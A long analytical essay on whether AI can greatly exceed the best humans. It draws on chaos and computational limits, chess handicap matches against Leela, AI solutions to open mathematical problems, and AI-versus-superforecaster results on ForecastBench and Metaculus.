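| Error in the first measurement | Useful length of forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 6 days |
| 0.05 degrees | 7 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | about 16 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | about 26 days |

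Halving the error in thermometer readings extends a weather forecast by one day, however good the thermometers already are. Thermometers a thousand times more precise extend it by ten days, and thermometers a million times more precise extend it by twenty. A brilliant forecaster can correct mistakes in the equations, but once the equations are right, the forecaster depends on the thermometers like everybody else.

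Chaos prevents some long-range forecasts, but it leaves others possible and doesn't always prevent control. We can forecast that July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next July. An agent that wants a particular outcome may not need a long forecast, because it can intervene. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann's plan to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. In the made-up weather system, someone who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and corrects half of the total error each day never lets it exceed 0.2 degrees. Similarly, a person can balance a broom on one hand without knowing which way it would otherwise have fallen.

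Chaos can even help an agent that intervenes. The daily doubling that ruins forecasts also magnifies a deliberate push, so a push of 0.1 degrees today makes a difference of 6.4 degrees in six days. But the agent has to know which push leads where, so this works only as far ahead as it can forecast well.

However, control does not necessarily need much intelligence. A reader commenting on Noahpinion points out that simple controllers already run most machines by responding quickly to deviations, without deep understanding. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees through a winter whose weather no meteorologist could forecast, because it reacts quickly and has a heater. Nobody has an equivalent of the heater for a hurricane, so an agent would have to build one before it could control the storm.

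### Searches that double with every variable

Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing barely helps. A plan with 40 yes-or-no decisions has about a trillion possible versions, and each further decision doubles the number. If a computer can check every version of a 40-decision plan in a day, one that is a thousand times faster can handle about 50 decisions in the same time, and one that is a million times faster can handle about 60.

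Gwern explains how sceptics conclude from this that AI will be weak. They argue that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are this hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them earns only slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gwern thinks each premise is questionable or false.

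The proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases. Typical cases are often much easier, and a nearly perfect answer often takes far less computation than a perfect one. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are already about 61 quadrillion routes, and checking them all for thousands of cities is hopeless. Yet mathematicians have found the best route through 85,900 points. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474 percent of the best possible one by 2007, which is equivalent to driving less than five kilometres too far on a 10,000-kilometre journey.

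An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow markings painted on the floor. Gwern's most telling example is the US National Security Agency. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency had many ways to read strongly encrypted messages without a mathematical breakthrough, such as stealing the keys or intercepting computers in the mail to plant hardware.

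Small advantages can also bring large rewards. A company whose better planning makes its deliveries 1 percent cheaper than its rivals' may win the whole contract. This doesn't happen everywhere, but the sceptic's argument holds only if it is rare.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI or people. That seems too strong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Gwern's essay argues that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, particularly when it describes approximate answers to average cases. Simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer, for example, is hard. But complexity theory gives no reason for the limit to fall near the human level, because people face the same mathematics with far slower hardware. Even if difficulty rises steeply with problem size for two agents, one can handle problems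 ten times as large as the other can.

### If intelligence has many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, denies that "smarter than humans" is a meaningful phrase, as all of the arguments so far assume. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that animals, humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so Kelly expects that no single machine will outdo people at every kind of thinking, just as none outdoes an average person at every physical task. Kelly also argues that each kind of thinking should have a maximum, because every known physical quantity is finite, and asks why humans could not already be at that maximum.

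Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors that few people would make, even in domains where the AI shows superhuman insight. An agent that plans a brilliant campaign but then makes an elementary blunder may achieve less than its best abilities suggest.

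Intelligence has many dimensions, but a mind that beats another at every ability is more intelligent however we weigh the abilities, and one that beats it at nearly all of them is more intelligent on any sensible weighting. Size works the same way. It isn't obvious whether a person is larger than a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The AI Futures Project's favourite answer to the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare is *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a partly joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that applies the usual arguments against superintelligence to size, to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human.

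If each mind is better at something important, their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, so it is better to ask what each mind can achieve. In Kelly's example, a squirrel's memory for acorns is superhuman but gives it no power over us. Likewise, an AI could be worse than people at many abilities without those weaknesses protecting anyone. But the example also weakens the case for large gains beyond the human level, because an AI could be superhuman at abilities that turn out to matter as little as finding acorns.

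Kelly's argument from finiteness is weaker, because we can know that a maximum exists without knowing where it is. The speed of light is finite, for example, but it is about 27 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly also argues that thinking alone cannot cure cancer because somebody has to run the experiments, but that would be true even if intelligence had no maximum.

### What copies and computers could add

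Smith leaves open whether individual intelligence peaks near the human level, but argues that AI could bring huge gains even if it does. The most obvious reason is that AIs can be copied. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, whereas anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more AIs. Smith compares this to finding a way to make land in the middle of any city.

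Another gain could come from tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without being able to write it down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, including the people at Zeiss, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread across many employees. A factory could record its workers and machines with cameras and sensors, and an AI could study the recordings, suggest small changes and learn from the results. This depends more on handling a lot of data quickly than on genius. Factories would still have to test the changes, and many of the tests would fail.

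Smith's most speculative idea is that there are "cloud laws", patterns too complex for people to understand or explain but regular enough for a machine to use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules of human language with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding the rules. If economies or turbulent air follow similar patterns, AI could do science that even large groups of brilliant people cannot. Chollet's external tools would not let people catch up, because people have to simplify a pattern before they can explain it to each other.

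Language may be an unusually favourable case, because models had an enormous amount of text to learn it from. By contrast, the United States has held only 60 presidential elections, and a learner can't find a pattern involving hundreds of variables in 60 examples unless it already knows a great deal about what to look for. Cloud laws are therefore most plausible where data are plentiful or a machine can easily make more. Smith treats the ability to find such laws as something that computers add to intelligence, whereas Towell counts the capacity to relate many things at once as part of intelligence. This difference in definition has no practical consequences, because they agree about what the machine could do.

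### Limits on one mind and limits on many

The limits that Chollet and Kelly propose would cap the quality of an individual mind, but not its speed or the number of copies. A mind at the cap that ran fifty times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about a week, and a thousand copies of it could work on a thousand different problems.

Irreducible error and chaos limit groups too. A thousand forecasters with the same information can't beat the best possible forecast from that information, although they could collect more. Computational hardness most limits the gains from speed and numbers, because a thousand copies dividing up a brute-force search can handle only about ten more variables than one copy could in the same time. A better method would help, but finding one depends on the quality of thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power implies no ceiling on speed or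 numbers.

Someone could accept Chollet's bound in full and still expect Amodei's country of geniuses, whose advantage lies mostly in speed and numbers.

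## How far above the best humans have machines gone in chess and mathematics?

Chess and mathematics are good places to look for a ceiling just above the human level because performance in them depends almost entirely on thinking, with no need to wait for cells to grow or permits to arrive. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate, and a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language.

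### Measuring the distance to perfect play

Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, depend only on the results of games. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player's expected score in one game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Suppose a player with a rating of 2,700 meets one with a rating of 2,900. Then *d* is 200, 10<sup>0.5</sup> is about 3.16, and the expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. The weaker player should collect about 24 points in 100 games. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain rating points, and players who do worse lose them.

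The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so it can't show how close either player is to perfection. If two people each did 1,000 sums and the one with fewer mistakes won, someone who averages one mistake would beat someone who averages ten almost every time, and someone who averages 500 would beat someone who averages 600 almost every time. Both contests are one-sided, but only the first pair has almost nothing left to learn. Scott Alexander makes the same point about chess in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026): if the best humans are 99 percent of the way to perfect play and machines are 99.9 percent, the machines could still win every game.

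A material handicap avoids this problem. For example, the stronger player may start without a knight, which is almost certainly enough for a perfect opponent to win every time. If a grandmaster loses with that advantage, the grandmaster's mistakes must have outweighed the extra knight. The largest handicap a machine can overcome is therefore a lower bound on how far its human opponents fall short of perfect play.

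### From one pawn to a rook

According to Alexander, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. The handicap needed is now about 2.4 pawns, and machines are taking somewhat longer to gain the third pawn than they took to gain the first two. In 2007 a chess program called Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest despite starting without a pawn, but the next year Rybka started without a knight against a player two titles below grandmaster and lost all four games. In 2020 another program, Komodo, also started without a knight and lost 5–1 to a grandmaster.

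The most striking recent results come from versions of Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, at the start of a game, a knight is worth about three pawns, a rook four and a queen eight. In the table, "fast" games give each player a few minutes and "slow" games give the human an hour or more.

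| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Pace | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Fast | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Fast | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Slow | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | Fast | 8½–½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | Slow | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | Fast | 14–20 |

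Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so the opponent's strength does not explain why Leela lost the first match and won the second. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a new neural network trained for handicap games. An engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between losing moves, whereas a good handicap player chooses the moves that people find hardest to answer. So the growth in the handicap partly reflects skill at exploiting human mistakes, which need not make an engine stronger against other engines. But the people did make those mistakes, so the handicap is still a fair measure of how far they were from perfect play.

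Leela did this with relatively little calculation. Against Benjamin it began by examining 20,000 positions per move, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million per second. Even 20,000 is far more than a person can consider, but most of the progress since 1997 has come from judging positions better.

Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2,909 in fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The extra time was worth almost 600 rating points to the humans, while Leela kept playing quickly. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the handicap programs, estimates that in slow games a rook makes an even match for a player rated about 2,400, and a knight for one rated about 2,600. A player rated 2,800 should then need less than a knight, which fits Alexander's figure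 of 2.4 pawns. However, neither of the slow events included one of today's best players, so that figure is only approximate.

In fast games, the best players need a handicap of more than a rook. Hikaru Nakamura expected rook odds to help him much more than knight odds had, but he lost 9½–4½, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, even though he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to beat a version that gave up its queen for a knight, a handicap of roughly five pawns. Titled players played hundreds of games against it, and only Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead.

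When each player has only one minute, a machine may beat very strong humans even without its queen. Kaufman reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum thread, that Leela had won 338 such games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players with online ratings above 3,000. Alexander mentions the AI model Fable's claim that no machine could overcome a queen handicap, and its prediction that perfect play would level off at three to five pawns above grandmasters. The one-minute games refute the claim unless it covers only slower chess. Alexander could not follow Fable's reasoning for the prediction.

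In the Jerusalem games, Leela beat people who had an extra rook by keeping the positions complicated until they had made enough small errors, or one large one. On an automatic accuracy score, where 100 percent means perfect play, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97 percent. Some people lost with 90 to 92 percent, a standard of play that normally wins games between masters.

### Doubled computers and solved games

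Extra computing adds less and less playing strength when chess engines play each other. In a test of Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, doubling the number of positions it examined from 2,000 to 4,000 per move added 303 rating points. Doubling it from about two million to four million added only 79. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes a larger experiment with newer engines, in which the gain kept shrinking until extra computing added almost nothing. One of them, Stockfish, needed fewer than 1,000 positions per move to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000 to beat a player of top human strength. Uri Blass writes in a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that doubling an engine's speed once added about 70 points but now adds close to zero for the best engines.

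This is probably because these engines are close to perfect play, as Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) predicted. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a slightly better engine can't force a win against one that makes only harmless errors. Ken Regan uses the Elo formula to estimate the highest possible rating in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). If the engine Stockfish 17 can score 25 percent against every possible opponent, no opponent can be rated more than about 200 points above it, which puts perfect play no higher than the 3800s. Regan finds the assumption plausible but has not proved it. Friedel guesses that the limit is about 4,000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026).

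Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882, set in 2014, is still the highest any human has reached (Howard, 2026, *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*). If perfect play is worth 3,800, the rating formula implies that Carlsen at his peak would draw about one game in 100 against a perfect player and win none. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so this comparison with people is rough. Still, there was a lot of room for improvement above the best human, and machines have now used up most of it, at least for winning ordinary games. There was more room to improve at winning from a bad position, and specialised training was still producing gains there after faster computers had almost stopped helping.

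Checkers left machines much less room to surpass the best humans. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that Jonathan Schaeffer proved the game a draw with perfect play, after 18 years of computing. The champion Marion Tinsley lost only seven games in 45 years, according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*. *Checker is solved* (2007) recounts that in 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's team had built. No machine could be far better than a player like that. Noughts and crosses leaves no room, since an attentive child can learn to play it perfectly. The best humans are far from perfect play in chess but very close to it in checkers, so there is nothing special about the human level itself.

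### Problems that had defeated mathematicians

Mathematicians have no ratings like those in chess, so the closest substitute is to test whether AI can solve problems that excellent mathematicians have long failed to solve. AI systems solved several of these in 2026.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. It implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below any large number *x* is never off by much more than √*x*. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

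The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line per second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to read it, but people only had to check that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the software ran properly. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, so the original length was a poor guide to how difficult the argument was. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer.

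Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model found a disproof in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians then verified it, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

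The Jacobian conjecture, which Noahpinion describes as an 87-year-old problem, concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The conjecture was that if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas can undo it. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so checking one requires little more than algebra. Terence Tao, who used AI to help understand the counterexample, called it extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

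In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. One is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. The proof checker Lean verified the disproof.

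These systems did what no mathematician had managed, but nobody knows how far above the best mathematicians that puts them. A theorem that people missed for 80 years might need an idea far beyond them, or an ordinary idea that nobody had tried. The public also hears about successes but rarely about failed attempts. And an AI may succeed where an equally insightful person fails because it can try thousands of approaches, when the person has time for only a few dozen in a career. That would be evidence that the AI works faster and makes more attempts, not that it thinks better. Tao's remark suggests that the number of attempts alone did not produce the Jacobian counterexample, at least not through blind search.

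The effects outside mathematics are uncertain too. Software already solves most practical linear programs quickly, so the new algorithm could save few people any time even if it is a great theoretical advance.

### Messier tasks

One reason to expect similar gains elsewhere is that people have been bad at guessing how far machines can surpass them. Kaufman doubts that anyone imagined, when the Leela project began, that it would soon beat grandmasters by wide margins after starting without a rook. The best humans were nearly perfect at checkers but far from perfect at chess, which is much more complicated. Running a company or a war is more complicated still, so people may be even further from the best possible decisions there. Rivals in business and war are also people, who make mistakes that a clever opponent can exploit. And many messy projects contain parts that a machine can check, such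 as whether a program passes its tests or a bridge design can carry the load.

The opposing argument is that chess and mathematics are unusual. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, says coding, mathematics and most administrative work suit AI because their solutions are relatively smooth and easy to verify, while most of what matters is neither. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

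Practice is also much faster in chess. It takes roughly 400 trials to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a strategy that succeeds 55 percent of the time from a coin toss. A chess program can play 400 quick games in an afternoon, but a company that launches one product a year would need 400 years. Simulations help only if they resemble the market closely enough. Chess also has no hidden information and no luck, so every loss comes from a mistake that better thinking could have prevented, whereas a company can make the best possible decision and still go bankrupt through bad luck or missing information.

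Readers of Alexander's draft objected that a chess engine can train on millions of games against itself. Alexander agrees that this makes chess unusually easy for AI, but answers that the handicap measures how far people are from the best possible play, however hard it is to build a machine that plays that well. He uses it this way to estimate how much room for improvement is left in forecasting. Easy access to practice therefore mainly affects whether anyone can build such a machine, and luck affects how much it could achieve.

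Chess also shows that a large enough advantage in resources can make up for a large gap in ability. Even with an extra rook, the best players can lose to Leela when they have three minutes, but Kaufman estimates that a strong master with the same extra rook and an hour and a half has an even chance. Outside chess, the less intelligent side may have more money, more allies and months to think, and it can sometimes refuse to compete.

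## Can AI forecast and persuade better than the best humans?

Few people who doubt large returns to intelligence have made a testable prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor did in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion.

Forecasting and persuasion both involve luck and missing information, unlike chess and mathematics. If AI became far better than people at them, that would be strong evidence that the gains continue in messy domains. Matching the best humans would be compatible with the prediction, and would leave open whether AI has reached a limit or will keep improving beyond the human level.

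### How ForecastBench compares people with machines

The example below compares a made-up forecaster's answers to three questions with prices on a prediction market. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 70 cents amounts to a forecast of 70 percent.

| Did it happen? | Forecaster | Squared error | Market | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
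| No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 5% | 0.9025 |

The forecaster's Brier score is the average of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which is 0.313. This beats the market's score of 0.384 by 0.071. The questions were hard, and both scores are worse than the 0.25 that answering 50 percent every time would have produced. Most of the forecaster's score comes from the third question.

ForecastBench uses this kind of subtraction to compare forecasters who answered different questions. In each round, AI systems answer 500 questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict.

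The human scores come from a single session. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered on July 21, 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. An AI that beats the market by more than 0.0173 on today's market questions ranks above them on that half of the benchmark. The other half consists of dataset questions, which have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

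For display, ForecastBench adds the average market error back and converts the result, *B*, to a scale on which perfect foresight scores 100 and a permanent answer of 50 percent scores 50:

Index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

In August 2026 the average market error was 0.0769, so the superforecasters had a *B* of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6 on market questions. Their index had been 80.3 in April. Their forecasts had not changed, but the pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's index. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable.

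### Parity, with asterisks

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the overall performance of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system, made by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

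The p-value for the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41 percent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results is evidence of a difference in accuracy, but they don't show that there is none. The Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warns that the link to the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable with time.

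AI reached parity with superforecasters a little earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected. Its estimate was November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Superforecasters had expected AI to take longer to beat the benchmark. Their median answer was 2028 in a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Some superforecasters added that an early win would not mean much, because new AI systems enter every two weeks and one of them would eventually beat the benchmark by luck.

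Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are sound. Its article *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people answering each one. An ordinary Good Judgment project uses at least 16. Since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, ForecastBench does not test the strongest form of that prediction.

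Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgement. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is close to a sports statistics question.

### Forecasting or copying?

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and an AI can do fairly well by repeating it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In Dominus's analysis, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models lowered their score by departing from it.

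Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, which is needed because a few of 527 useless forecasters would beat the market by luck. The two that came closest were Cassi's system, which beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220, and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.0173. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to look at them without the correction. When tested that way, both probably add information beyond the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

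Copying market prices explains why weak systems score respectably, but not why the best systems tie with the superforecasters. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some used them as a starting point.

The comparison could also make today's AI look worse than it is, because it assumes that beating the market is as hard in 2026 as it was in 2024. If the markets have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, beating the price by the same margin takes more skill than it used to.

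### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus runs a fairer test, in which AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The AI systems, or bots, had an hour and a half and could not see what the professionals thought. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions and compared the two teams on 99 questions.

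For an event that happened, a bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of this table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 60 percent.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
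|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figure. The professionals' lead was too small, given the variation between questions, to be evidence that they were better (p = 0.935). As individuals, the professionals still looked slightly stronger. Four beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

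This is the closest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it involves skilled people working as a team. The results so far have not contradicted it. In the spring, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Even at the top of that range, the bots would have given 61.4 percent to an event that the professionals gave 60 percent. The summer result is less precise. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots may have had a modest lead that the contest was too small to detect.

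Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with the AI company Preseen, used to think forecasting depended heavily on the judgement people acquire from living in the world. He changed his mind during 2026, and writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that he now thinks people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished Summer Metaculus Cup, though a tournament of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck.

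He also observes that top human forecasters already use AI for research. The contests therefore partly compare AI with people who use it, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about. This makes the contests weaker evidence of how AI compares with unaided people.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 19 review of the field, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July comparison. He concluded that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions but is weaker on conditional ones, such as how a particular party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. These questions matter more for steering the world, because an agent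 choosing between plans needs to know what each would lead to.

Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in November. One surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a 5 percent chance should sometimes happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

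### How much room is left?

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case for whether the human level is special. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

Daniel Reeves disagrees about both the likely result and its importance. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he cites a study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets were only very slightly better than simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and cinema takings. Reeves thinks most events we care about are like next month's weather, so even a superintelligence could barely improve on simple rules for predicting them. He expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next few years, though he says "all bets are off" for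 an actual superintelligence.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that the markets' advantage was small only in absolute terms. For football, the simple model used each team's win-loss record, while an even simpler one used only which team was playing at home. Going from the simple model to the market reduced the error half as much as going from the even simpler model to the simple one. For films, the simple model already used the number of screens a film would open on and the number of people searching for it. Those facts alone distinguish most blockbusters from most obscure films.

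Sport is also unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. In those games, the typical error in the predicted margin was 13.0 points for one market and 13.5 for the model with team records, so the market's advantage was still small. Alexander replies that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. By his figures, good forecasters beat always answering 50 percent by 0.13 Brier points on Metaculus questions, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04.

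I think Alexander is right that the sports results do not set a limit for geopolitics. But a bigger gap between skilled forecasters and coin-tossing doesn't show that forecasts can get much better. Many Metaculus questions are easy, such as whether one friendly country will bomb another next month, and anyone who gets those right will score far better than someone who always answers 50 percent.

Alexander then makes three rough estimates of how well the best possible forecaster could do, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. The final column shows the average probability that such a forecaster would give to events that the market priced at 50 percent and that later happened.

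| Assumed size of the remaining gain | Best possible score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the market's gain over simple models in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| As large, relative to differences between experts, as the machines' lead in chess | 85 | 62% |

These gains would be worth a lot, although they look small. Suppose an AI can split a large number of 50 percent questions into a likelier half, in which 64 percent of the events happen, and a less likely half, in which 36 percent do. If it forecasts exactly those probabilities, its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.64 × 64 + 0.36 × 36, or about 54 percent, which is Alexander's lowest estimate. A trader who could buy the likelier contracts at 50 cents would make an average of 14 cents on each, a return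 of 28 percent. To average 62 percent, the AI would need to split the questions into groups of roughly 75 and 25 percent, which would raise the return to about 50 percent.

Such profits would not last, because each purchase moves the price. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. The supply of mispriced contracts limited its returns before its ability did.

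The estimates are shaky, as Alexander admits. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps on it do not represent equal improvements, and he got some of the numbers from AI-assisted back-of-the-envelope calculations. The second estimate depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander uses 50, based on the team's own account of its record. That is 15 points above the professionals, so he puts the limit at 50 + 15 = 65. One of his reviewers suggested that 40 would be more realistic. With that score, the same reasoning puts the limit at 40 + 5 = 45, below his most pessimistic estimate. The chess estimate is even more sensitive to Samotsvety's score, because it multiplies the gap between the team and the professionals by three.

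None of the estimates measures irreducible error, which is the error that would remain even if forecasters made the best possible use of the available information. Each estimate assumes that the next gain will be about as large as some past gain. That is a sensible guess about progress, but the size of the irreducible error would not depend on how much people had improved before. The best evidence will be whether the bots' scores keep rising after they pass the professionals. The latest change, from −1.25 to −0.26, is too small to show a direction.

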